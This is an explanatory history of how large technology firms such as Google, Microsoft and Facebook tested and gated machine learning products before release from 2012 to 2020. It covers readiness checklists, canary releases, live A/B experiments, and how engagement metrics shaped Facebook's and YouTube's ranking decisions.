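# How Technology Firms Reviewed Machine Learning Products Before Release, 2012–2020

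## Products, firms and the meaning of a launch gate

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a training procedure derives a program's behaviour from them. Between 2012 and 2020, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Netflix and other large technology firms released machine learning products to billions of people. These products recognised faces in photographs, ranked posts and films, chatted, and suggested replies to email. The firms checked them before or during release. Engineers tested the models and the systems around them, and analysts ran experiments on live users. Later in the period, committees and auditors assessed whether projects met the company's published principles. Some of these reviewers could stop a release, while others could only comment on it. A launch gate is a check that a product or model must pass before it reaches users, with someone able to stop the release.

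### Why ordinary testing does not settle readiness

A programmer who writes payroll software can specify beforehand what sum it must print for given hours at a given rate. Testing consists largely of comparing the program's output with that specification. People may argue about whether the tests are thorough enough, but they agree on what a correct answer is.

Nobody can write a specification of that kind for recognising a friend's face. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), pointed out that engineers need machine learning precisely when they cannot express the behaviour they want as program logic. Instead, they collect examples, such as photographs with the right names attached, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. They then test the model on examples they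 kept back and calculate how often it is right, for instance 95 per cent of the time. This rate doesn't show which photographs the model will get wrong, and it holds only as long as users upload photographs like the ones in the test.

A pass also does not carry over from one version to the next. In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one module and retest only that module. In a learned model, a change to one input can shift the weight of all the others, which Sculley and colleagues summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A live model can also affect its own future training data. People click on what a recommender shows them, and engineers train the next version on those clicks. Sculley and colleagues warned that such loops make a model's behaviour hard to predict before release.

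The contrast with hand-written software is one of degree, though. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, observed that software engineers routinely cope with weak or wrong specifications and with components that interact unexpectedly. The firms already used practices such as code review and staged releases to handle these problems, and they carried those practices over to machine learning.

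### Three product families

Facer, Facebook's face recogniser, is fairly typical of the image recognition products. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software found every face in a photo, then used a model specific to one user to estimate how likely each face was to belong to one of that user's top friends who had switched face recognition on. Facebook used the estimates to suggest whom to tag. Engineers rarely retrained the general model, after "many months" according to one passage of the paper and "every few years" according to another. A per-user model took a few seconds to train, and training began whenever enough new photos had come in. Reviewers had time to study the general model, but could not practically inspect each per-user model.

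Recommendation and ranking products choose what to show people and in what order. Facebook's News Feed, for example, picked from thousands of candidate posts each time someone visited. Hazelwood and colleagues reported that Facebook trained the News Feed model daily and kept training it on live data in between. Advertising models went out of date even faster, and one that was a day old performed measurably worse than one that was an hour old. *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2020) reported that Facebook's training runs for recommendation models increased sevenfold in eighteen months.

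Chatbots and text suggestion make up the remaining family. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot for open-ended conversation, in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), written by its developers, reports that XiaoIce had 660 million active users and was in its sixth generation by July 2018. By then Microsoft had released 230 "skills", separate abilities such as writing a poem from a photograph or comforting an unhappy user, at a rate of about one a week. Developers first tried a skill on recruited testers. They then released it to the public and tracked how many people used it, a stage they called a market study, and could retire it later.

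Google was more cautious with Smart Reply, which offered three short answers to an incoming email. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported in *Smart Reply* (2016) that the feature assisted with 10 per cent of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. People send many replies that a company would not want to suggest (the paper's examples include "Leave me alone" and "thanks hon!"), so the engineers let the model choose only from a list they had assembled in advance, partly with the help of human raters. The system described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) still used a fixed list. The list restored a little of the missing specification, because Google could know every sentence the product might offer, though not which email it would appear under. Privacy rules let engineers inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences, and Kannan and colleagues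 acknowledged that this complicated both debugging and verifying the model's quality.

### A gate in practice, and some terms

The best early view of a launch gate comes from Google's search engine. Search staff met every Thursday for a "Quality Launch Review" to decide which changes would go live. Google's *Video! The search quality meeting, uncut (annotated)* (2012) shows the meeting of 1 December 2011, which considered a change to spelling suggestions for searches of more than ten words. The change affected only 0.1 per cent of traffic, but an analyst from outside the team that built it had still studied its effects and gave a separate opinion on whether it was good for users. Analysts' reports for these meetings sometimes ran past 25 pages. The journalist Danny Sullivan, who had sat in on a similar meeting in October 2011, wrote in Search Engine Land's *An Unprecedented Video Glimpse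 Into How Google Crafts Its Search Results* that staff approved good changes and held weak ones back, perhaps to rework or abandon them. The meeting was a gate because it could hold changes back. Much of Google's ranking was still hand-tuned at the time, so the footage is better evidence for the form of a gate than for how firms reviewed learned models.

A weekly review meeting can handle a surprising number of changes. According to company figures in Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, Google launched 1,653 changes to search in 2016, based on 9,800 experiments on live traffic and many more offline tests. When engineers retrain a model every hour, people can still approve its design, but an automatic check has to approve each new version because a weekly meeting is too infrequent.

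Reviewers at a gate often rely on an A/B test, a randomised experiment that compares outcomes for users given the new version and users given the old one. They may also look at slices, which are subsets of data or users, such as one country or one skin-tone group, on which engineers measure performance separately. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of readiness tests from Google, illustrates why slices matter with a case in which global accuracy rises by 1 per cent while accuracy in one country falls by half.

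Both methods measure what happens in ordinary use. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave before others do. It suits products whose users may be hostile or merely curious, because a sample of ordinary conversations contains very few of the worst ones.

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as recorded in a public database. A postmortem is an account written after a failure that explains what happened and why. Outsiders mostly learn about the problems that got through a launch gate, through incidents and postmortems, because firms seldom publish cases in which a gate stopped one.

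### Does it work, does it work for everyone, should it exist

Whether a product works, whether it works for everyone, and whether a company should offer it are separate questions, and a product can pass on one and fail on another. A company can test whether software that suggests names for faces in photos works by measuring how many faces it finds and how often it attaches the right name. To test whether it works for everyone, the company has to repeat those measurements for separate groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad rate for a smaller group. Outside auditors found that commercial face analysis software had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Error rates cannot settle whether a company should name people in photos at all. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, about a decade after launch, and did not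 cite poor accuracy as the reason.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues distinguished reliability from acceptability with an example from environmental studies: a power plant can produce electricity reliably while polluting. The team, most of whom worked at Google, argued that a firm needs a separate structure for judging whether a system meets its ethical standards, because the usual quality checks are designed for goals such as accuracy or profit. They also wanted the findings to inform a decision to abandon a product. An engineer with a good test set can determine whether a model is accurate, but has no special authority on whether the firm should build it and usually no power to cancel it.

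Early gates dealt almost entirely with whether a product worked. For its Thursday meeting in 2012, Google listed relevance, spam, latency, cost and effects on different languages as considerations. By the time Google published its figures for 2023, legal and privacy experts also took part in approving search changes.

### When each kind of review reached the public record

The list below gives an early public document for each kind of review, with the date it was published or announced. The practices are often older than the documents, and earlier documents may exist.

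- **March 2012, the launch meeting.** Google released its footage of the search review. The previous August Singhal (2011), in *Another look under the hood of search*, had already promised that Google would not launch a change unless experiments showed that it helped users.
- **September 2012, live experiments on recommendations.** At a conference on recommender systems, Kohavi (2012), then at Microsoft, told how an experiment at Amazon rescued shopping-cart recommendations that a senior manager wanted to stop. The same year, Netflix's Gomez-Uribe, in *Challenges and Limitations in the Offline and Online Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, described A/B testing as already in wide use.
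- **October 2014, ethical review of research.** Facebook had altered the News Feeds of a small fraction of its users for a week in January 2012 to see whether moods spread, and publication of the results caused an outcry. Schroepfer (2014), in *Research at Facebook*, announced an internal panel to review research on sensitive subjects such as emotions.
- **March 2016, adversarial testing of chatbots.** Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch and, in its apology, described the stress tests it had run beforehand.
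- **2017, engineering readiness and tests by group.** Google's ML Test Score covered both, with a test for "considerations of inclusion" among its 28.
- **June 2018, principles review.** Google published its AI Principles and undertook to assess projects against them.
- **October 2018, model cards.** Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed these short public documents giving a model's intended use, its test results by group and its limits.
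- **January 2020, internal audit.** Raji and colleagues set out a full procedure for auditing a system before launch.

The question of whether a study of users should be done at all appears in the record as early as 2014, but Google did not publish principles covering its AI products until 2018.

### No general law, and a thin record

No general law required firms to put these products through such reviews. The maker of a news feed had no duty like that of medical device makers, which, as Raji and colleagues noted, US federal regulations oblige to keep records of design decisions, tests and risks at every stage of development. Even the federal rules on research with human subjects did not bind Facebook in the mood study, since it was a private firm without federal research funding, although the involvement of Cornell University researchers created a grey area, according to Relias Media's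 *Special Report*.

The duties that regulators imposed on individual companies concerned privacy. In March 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled charges over Google's social network Buzz and for the first time required a company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme. The programme had to address risks in "new and existing products", as quoted in Proskauer's *FTC/Google Settlement Marks Two Firsts in FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2011). A similar order in 2012 required Facebook to undergo outside audits every two years for twenty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*. In July 2019 the FTC went further and ordered Facebook to carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product before implementing it. This came close to an externally imposed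 launch gate, but it applied only to Facebook and did not require the company to check whether a model worked equally well for everyone. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation required firms from May 2018 to assess high-risk uses of personal data beforehand. It covered many of these products because they used personal data, but it set no standard for model performance.

Firms had little obligation to document anything, so evidence from before about 2015 is thin. It consists largely of what companies chose to show: a video of one meeting, a blog post and conference talks. Search is the best documented product, while early reviews of image recognition and chatbots left almost no record. Independent witnesses were rare, and Sullivan counted only three journalists who had ever seen a Google launch meeting. Sullivan heard no talk of revenue there and believed that was normal, but conceded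 that a cynic would expect staff to avoid the subject in front of a visitor.

Firms may have held reviews that the public record does not show. Schroepfer mentioned that Facebook already had a privacy review for products and research, but the announcement did not describe it further. Even the new research panel was hard to judge from outside. Fox News reported that it had no external reviewers, and a commentator at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) called the guidelines unclear and asked whether the panel's members had any training in research ethics and whether a researcher could appeal. Facebook (2016) later referred readers to a fuller account in a law review.

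Documents from after 2015 are more detailed and sometimes more candid, but most still come from employees describing their own company's methods. They are good evidence that a procedure existed and what it involved, but much weaker evidence of how often it stopped a launch, because almost no firm published that number.

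## Engineering readiness tests and gradual rollout

The ML Test Score, a 28-test checklist by Breck and colleagues, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a firm checked machine learning models before release. They wrote it mainly for models, such as those for ranking and advertising, that train continuously on new data and run on servers to answer requests almost instantly, but they expected most of the tests to suit other products too. Nearly all the tests check whether a product works. Two directly check whether it works for everyone, and none addresses whether the company should offer it.

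### From training data to full traffic

The checks begin with the data. Engineers write a schema, a file stating what they expect of each feature (an input to the model, such as a user's country). For instance, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. A program compares incoming data with the schema and alerts the engineers when they differ. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) described the Google platform that automated much of this work, and explained why testing the model alone is not enough. If the training data accidentally include the answer the model is meant to predict, the model will do very well on the examples held back for testing, which also contain the answer. It will do badly with real users, because the answer is not yet known.

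Before any user is exposed to a newly trained model, an automated system measures its quality on data held back from training. Breck and colleagues write that this system "must either bless the model or veto it". If it vetoes the model, the old version stays in service. The system acts as a launch gate, although people choose what it measures and the scores a model needs to pass.

Breck and colleagues suggested setting pass marks for individual slices as well as for the whole. Their examples include an absolute threshold, under which the error on a slice must stay below 5 per cent, and an incremental one, under which the error must change by less than 1 per cent from the previously released model. If the 1 per cent means a percentage point, a slice whose error rises from 2 to 4.5 per cent in one release passes the absolute test but fails the incremental one. If the error instead rises from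 2 per cent by 0.8 points with each release, the slice passes the incremental test every time but fails the absolute test at the fourth release, when its error reaches 5.2 per cent. Neither threshold protects a group that the team has not defined as a slice.

Choosing thresholds is difficult because a model that trains on changing data will always vary a little. Thresholds that are too tight produce so many alerts that engineers begin to ignore them, while thresholds that are too loose miss real faults. Baylor and colleagues reported that most of the bugs they had met caused dramatic changes that loose thresholds could catch, but they acknowledged a strong selection bias, since they might not have noticed subtler bugs.

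A model that passes its readiness tests goes on to a canary release, in which engineers give it a small share of live traffic and raise the share only if it behaves well. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version of a web service that fails on 20 per cent of the requests it receives. Releasing it to 5 per cent of traffic instead of everywhere at once reduces the overall failure rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A rise that small is easy to miss in the service's total figures, so engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service and pause or reverse the release if the canary does much worse.

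Canaries are good at exposing mismatches between a model and the software that runs it. In Breck and colleagues' example, engineers train a model with a new version of a machine learning library, and servers still running the old version fail to load it. Canaries are less suited to judging the quality of a model's answers. For its example service, Google recommended watching whether requests succeed and how long they take, but a film recommender can make poor suggestions while responding quickly and reporting success every time. An A/B test can measure such differences, but according to *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, it can take days to gather enough data, while engineers want a canary to finish in minutes or hours. Frequent releases shorten the time further. Google strongly advised running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases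 a new model every hour has less than an hour to watch each one.

Monitoring continues once the model serves all traffic. An advertising team soon learns whether a user clicked, so it can measure accuracy almost in real time. Where feedback is slower, Breck and colleagues suggested that human raters label a sample of logged requests. They also recommended checking whether predicted probabilities match outcomes. For example, about 90 per cent of the events to which a model gives a 90 per cent chance should happen.

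When quality drops, engineers roll back to an earlier version of the model. Breck and colleagues wanted operators to practise this outside emergencies. Rolling back can involve more than swapping files, because an old model may depend on old definitions of its features. For this reason, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a released model depends on. It also shows that the release sequence has changed little, since it describes canary releases and A/B tests as ways to make up for the limits of offline evaluation. Before these steps, engineers may run a shadow deployment, logging a new model's outputs on live requests without showing them to users.

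### Training/serving skew

A model can pass its offline tests and still fail because the inputs it receives in service differ from those it received in training. Engineers call this difference training/serving skew. It often arises because a firm computes the same feature with two programs, one for training that engineers can easily change for experiments and one for serving that runs fast. When engineers invent a new feature, they also have to reconstruct its past values from other stored data, because nobody recorded them at the time.

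Google Play, the company's app store, used a ranking model to choose which apps to show on its main page. When the team compared one day's training data with the same day's logs from the live service, it found a few features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. The model had learned to use information it did not receive when ranking apps for real visitors. Baylor and colleagues reported that removing this skew between training and live data raised the app installation rate from that page by 2 per cent in an A/B test. Held-back examples would not normally expose this kind of fault, because engineers draw them from the same data as the training examples.

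Breck and colleagues advised teams to check for skew by logging a sample of live requests, giving each an identifier, and later comparing each request's features with those the training program computes for it. The values should be identical. A less demanding method compares summary statistics, such as averages and the share of missing values. Google's TFX platform prevented one form of skew by packaging the code that transforms features with the trained model, so that training and serving used the same code.

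### How the score works

Breck and colleagues divided the 28 tests into four groups of seven.

| Group | What the seven tests cover |
|---|---|
| Data | Schema; benefit of each feature; cost of each feature; rules on which features are allowed; privacy controls; speed of adding features; tests of feature code |
| Model | Code review; agreement between offline and live measures; tuning of training settings; effect of a model's age; comparison with a simpler model; quality on slices; inclusion |
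| Infrastructure | Reproducible training; tests of model code; a test of the whole pipeline; validation before serving; step-by-step debugging; canary release; rollback |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes in data sources; inputs that fit the schema; training/serving skew; age of the live model; invalid numbers; speed and memory use; quality on live data |

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the documented results, and a full point for setting up a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points within each of the four groups, and the lowest total is the final score.

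A team with 4 points for data, 5 for the model, 3.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring would receive a final score of 1, the lowest of the four, despite earning 13.5 points in all. An average would give it about 3.4 and put its system among those fit for critical work. Under the minimum rule, automating the two remaining model tests would not raise the score, but automating a second monitoring test would double it. Breck and colleagues chose this rule because they considered all four groups important, but they recognised that engineers might be discouraged when their work did not raise the score.

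| Final score | How Breck and colleagues interpreted it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer to a research project than a finished product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics; may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
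| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

The team in the example falls into the second band, the one with possible "serious holes in reliability".

The minimum rule stops a team from neglecting a whole group of tests, but not from skipping a particular one. The inclusion test covers matters such as whether features correlate strongly with protected characteristics and whether predictions differ between groups of users. A team that skips it and automates the other 27 tests scores 7, 6, 7 and 7, for a final score of 6, which counts as exceptional. If the team also checks slices only by hand, its final score drops to 5.5, which is still exceptional. A team can skip the privacy test just as easily. Breck and colleagues deliberately gave every test the same weight, reasoning that priorities differ between teams and that any added test is an improvement. Teams also earn points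 for running a test whatever the result, although the accompanying advice was to fix the system when a test fails.

A later framework from the travel company Booking.com closed this gap. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) sets out five levels of maturity. Even the lowest requires that a system be checked for undesired bias and found to have none, so a system that skips the check cannot make up for it elsewhere. Booking.com expected the highest level only of systems critical to its business, such as those that bring in more than 1 per cent of yearly revenue.

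### What 36 teams at Google had in place

Breck and colleagues went through the rubric in structured interviews with 36 Google teams from a range of product areas. No test was used by more than 80 per cent of the teams, although at least half had done something towards most tests. Skew monitoring was among the least used, even though skew had caused failures in production for many teams. Few teams tested the whole pipeline from data to deployment, partly because teams often trained models with a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

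Canary releases were common, mostly because many teams already had release software that made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another. Breck and colleagues also thought that teams relied on canaries to find problems they could have caught much earlier, since a canary comes long after the engineering decisions that caused the fault.

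The interviews also revealed gaps in what teams checked. A team running a global service realised that it could not detect poor predictions confined to a single country. It relied heavily on its own members' experience of using the product, which provided little evidence about users unlike them. Another team found a thousand-line file of untested code that produced its model's features. Several teams assumed that a larger service supplying their data would catch any faults in it. Others assumed that engineers on the larger system they fed into would notice bad predictions.

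A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because it dealt only with sound waves, saying "we just get vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked whether the team had checked performance on African American Vernacular English or sought diversity among the people it hired to rate results. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had considered neither and said it would address both. The score could not have revealed these omissions, because the team could have ignored inclusion and still received a top rating.

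### Incentive or gate

The ML Test Score was meant to encourage teams to test their systems. Breck and colleagues set no minimum score for release and gave nobody the power to hold back a low-scoring product. They modelled the score on Test Certified, an earlier Google programme for ordinary software described in Google's *Testing Overview*. Test Certified had five levels, and an internal dashboard showed every team's level so that teams would compete to reach higher ones. Its organisers considered asking senior leaders to make testing compulsory but decided that a mandate would clash with Google's culture. The programme helped more than 1,500 projects before an automated system replaced it in 2015.

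Some of the 28 tests create gates once a team adopts them, most obviously the automated system that can block a model, but each team decided whether to adopt them. When Google built automatic validation into TFX, no product team had asked for it, and few turned it on after hearing what it did. Baylor and colleagues explained that teams could easily see the setup work and computing it required, but not the benefit. Validation did not improve a model, and a failed check could leave a team serving an old one. Teams became eager for it after a failure it would have prevented. The developers therefore planned to turn validation on by default, which would probably have changed what teams did more than a score would.

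Google did have human gatekeepers for launches in general. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes Google's Launch Coordination Engineers, a team set up in 2004 that audited new services and signed off on those it judged safe. The process involved almost every part of the company. The team averaged five engineers and handled about 1,500 launches in three and a half years, using a checklist that covered topics such as computing capacity, backups and gradual rollout. Each question had to be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster. Engineers tended to avoid steps they found burdensome, so the team gave low-risk launches a much shorter list.

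"Safe" in this process meant that the service would stay up. One question was whether users could abuse the product, and the recommended response was to limit how many requests each could send. A chatbot with such a limit could still produce abusive messages itself. Google defined a launch as new code that made a visible change to an application. Read literally, this definition excludes a model retrained on new data with the same code, even if its behaviour changes considerably.

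A firm can use a readiness score as a release gate. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?*, a 2026 paper on software packages called Skills, describes a score for how adequately each package is tested, with a mandatory pass mark of 80 per cent. At the first assessment, 57 of 157 packages fell short, and their developers had to improve the tests before release. Like the ML Test Score, this score measures how thoroughly a team tests, so a pass does not guarantee that the product behaves well.

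### Microsoft's account

Microsoft's practices looked broadly similar, though the evidence is less specific about who could stop a release. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 14 Microsoft staff, mostly senior, and survey replies from 551 people on internal AI mailing lists. It describes a nine-stage workflow, from deciding what a model should do, through collecting and labelling data, to evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Engineers often returned to an earlier stage, for example to gather new data when the old data no longer resembled real use.

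Teams tested changes in "flights", Microsoft's term for limited live releases, and kept score cards recording how long each flight had run and how it performed on several metrics. They also tested combinations of changes. In a product with several models, improving one can make the whole product worse if engineers have tuned the others to its old behaviour. People evaluated results for more sensitive kinds of data, and one respondent described examining errors by hand to work out why a model did badly on a particular category.

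Amershi and colleagues also built a maturity score, which averaged respondents' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how far they agreed with six statements about a stage of their work. The statements covered, for example, whether their team had documented the stage, automated it and measured its effectiveness. A team that rated itself 1 on automation and 5 on everything else would get 4.3, whereas under Google's rule a weak group of tests would have determined the result. The Microsoft score correlated with how effective respondents thought their teams were, but both figures were self-assessments and the researchers had no objective measure to compare them with. They presented the score as a way for teams to assess themselves, with no bearing on whether a product could launch.

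Updating, evaluating and deploying models ranked fourth on the list of challenges among respondents with the most AI experience and fifteenth among those with the least. Amershi and colleagues thought this was probably because experienced staff got the harder jobs. They covered fairness and accountability in one short paragraph, where they said that Microsoft had asked all teams to follow its principles but that the details were outside the study.

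The work also remained manual. The engineers Shankar and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* described on-call rotations and hand-written rules, although the researchers had expected automation to take over much of deployment.

### Which failures these checks addressed

Google's failure records support the emphasis on ordinary release engineering. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience with one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines and found that most outages had little to do with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) attributed 30 per cent of the outages to machine learning itself and 40 per cent to distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many machines, and listed poorly validated rollouts among the usual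 causes. Canary releases and quick rollback are well suited to such failures.

However, an outage study can include only what a company recorded as an outage. A pipeline that stops delivering models sets off alarms, but one that delivers a model with twice the error rate for a small group of users may not. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) told other reliability engineers that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents therefore first become known in public.

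## Live user experiments as the gate for recommendation systems

Firms used A/B tests to decide whether a new ranking model should replace the old one, because canary releases seldom reveal that a recommender's choices have got worse. The outcome depended on what analysts counted, which was mostly what people did on the site: clicks, minutes watched, comments and return visits.

### From an offline score to a launch decision

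*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described a system in which one model picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos and another ranked them. YouTube's engineers guided development with offline scores, which measured how well a model predicted viewing in held-back records. They relied on live experiments for the final judgement, because the two did not always agree. Past records cover only the videos that the old system showed, so engineers could learn little from them about how viewers would react to different ones.

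Before testing a new model on users, engineers can run it and the current one on the same sample of requests and measure how much the results differ. Zinkevich recommended this as an easy early check in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practices. If the results barely differ, a live test will probably show little. If they differ a lot, the engineers need to make sure the change is good. Zinkevich also warned engineers against relying on their own taste, since they are too close to the product to stand in for its users.

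Next, the firm assigns a small share of users to the new model at random. Zigmond, an engineering manager at Google, uses the question of whether adverts make people use YouTube less to show in his slides why randomisation is needed. Heavy viewers see more adverts because they watch more, so comparing people who saw many adverts with people who saw few could make adverts seem to increase viewing. Random assignment removes this bias. Even YouTube's smallest experiments included about 200,000 cookies a day, each identifying a browser and so, roughly, a viewer.

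Analysts then compare the two groups on the main metric and on guardrail metrics, which must not worsen even if the main metric improves. Zinkevich gave the example of Alice, an engineer whose new feature raises the app install rate. At the launch review, someone points out that daily active users have dropped by 5 per cent, and the team decides not to launch.

Zinkevich called launch decisions "a proxy for long-term product goals". In his example, Alice's model learns to predict installs because installs are easy to record, and reviewers look at daily users and revenue because an A/B test can measure them. The team ultimately wants to know whether the product will be useful and thriving in five years, which no test can measure. Zinkevich advised against training a model to determine whether users are happy or whether the product improves their well-being. Both matter, but they are so hard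 to measure that people have to use their judgement.

Guardrails also make teams more likely to keep the version already running. Zinkevich imagined one version of a product with 1 million daily users and $4 million in daily revenue, and another with 2 million users and $2 million. A team running either version would be unlikely to switch to the other, because the predicted gain might not materialise and the team would lose something it cares about. The decision is easy only when no metric gets worse, so it is hard for a change that makes a feed less hostile but reduces the number of comments.

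### YouTube's launch metric

In 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos, and later its search results, to favour videos that kept people watching. Covington and Adams explained that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers open but do not finish. YouTube justified the search change with experimental results that showed "less clicking, more watching". In another post, YouTube gave a commercial reason. People watched over 4 billion hours a month on the site, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do".

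By 2016 the ranking model estimated how long people would watch each video it might offer, and engineers kept adjusting the ranking formula in response to A/B tests that measured watch time, among other things. If a firm trains a model to increase watch time and then judges it by watch time, the test shows whether the training worked, but not whether more watching is good for the viewer.

### How a harmful change can pass

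In a hypothetical test, every user watches 60 minutes a day under the old model. The new model suits nine in ten users slightly better and the rest much worse.

| Group | Share of users | Old model (minutes a day) | New model (minutes a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 60 | 62 | +3.3% |
| Minority | 10% | 60 | 48 | −20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60 | 60.6 | +1% |

Of every hundred users, ninety gain 2 minutes each and ten lose 12 minutes each. The total gain is 180 minutes and the total loss is 120, so the average rises by 0.6 minutes per person. The average counts every minute equally, so many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. If the team uses daily active users as a guardrail, that number may not fall, because people who watch 48 minutes still visit every day, and the change passes. Measuring the minority separately would expose the problem, but only if the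 team knew which users to include.

Slicing doesn't help when the harm comes from watching more. Suppose instead that watch time stays at 60 minutes for nine users in ten and rises to 66 for the rest, because the new model recommends videos they watch late into the night and regret. The average is again 60.6 minutes. An analyst who isolates this group will see a 10 per cent gain in watch time and may well count it as the best result in the test.

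### What Facebook's gate protected

Facebook used live experiments to decide whether to release new models for its News Feed. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports the process as described by Krishna Gade, the feed's engineering manager from 2016 to 2018. A team tested each new model on a small subset of users and measured the effect on likes, comments and shares. If the model reduced engagement too much, the team discarded it. Otherwise the team released it and kept monitoring it, and engineers received an alert every few days that a measure such as likes or comments had dropped. The process applied both to models that ranked posts and to those that caught posts breaking Facebook's rules.

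A harmful effect can count as a success in these experiments. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that in 2016 a Facebook researcher, Monica Lee, told the company internally that its own recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups. An experiment that counted joins as engagement would have favoured a model that produced more of them. Facebook declined to say how it had dealt with Lee's findings but said it had since built a strong "integrity" team to work on problems such as misinformation and hate speech.

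### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would do more to encourage interaction between friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Facebook scored posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers for how closely the people involved were connected. Three long comments attacking a post could earn it as many points as 90 likes.

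When Facebook decided in 2017 to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, at least one employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The Week reported the warning in *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a summary of Merrill and Oremus's (2021) investigation, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

Zuckerberg said publicly that people would probably spend less time on Facebook after the change, and they did. The company was willing to let this important measure of engagement fall, but it was worried about others. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and had mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

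Other evidence was less favourable. Data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, and many thought their feeds had got worse. One memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. But researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive material now did best. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative.

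### What staff proposed and management accepted

Facebook's staff proposed and tested several remedies for the 2018 change and for older problems with the feed. The table below lists five of them. The details come from the investigations already mentioned, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), and Nieman Lab (2021).

| Proposal | What staff expected or found | What management did |
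|---|---|---|
| Reduce the influence of hyperactive users ("Sparing Sharing") | Better defences against spam and manipulation | Approved it, but cut its weight by 80 per cent |
| Suggest a wider range of groups to join | Less polarisation, possibly less engagement | Took up few of this team's proposals |
| Stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Less false content on civic and health topics | Approved it for those topics, but resisted a wider release |
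| Demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world" | Less objectionable content, but fewer visits | Approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits |
| Give the "angry" reaction no weight | Less misinformation and no loss of activity | Adopted it |

The rule behind these decisions appears most clearly in an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem. Stepanov had asked Zuckerberg to extend the reshare change beyond civic and health topics. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to the memo, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This meant that a material loss in MSI, the measure staff held responsible for the problem, could block a remedy.

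Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that every significant proposal from the integrity teams also needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments, as well as from engineering managers. Staff called this process "Eat Your Veggies", and disagreements went to Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, who helped to set up the process, said it addressed a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, said he wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the vetting, and that he and other executives had approved some changes. Reviewing a ranking change's side effects before launch is sensible, but this process added a hurdle for changes designed to reduce hostility. Those changes also had to pass the engagement test, on which a change that raised hostility along with comments could do well.

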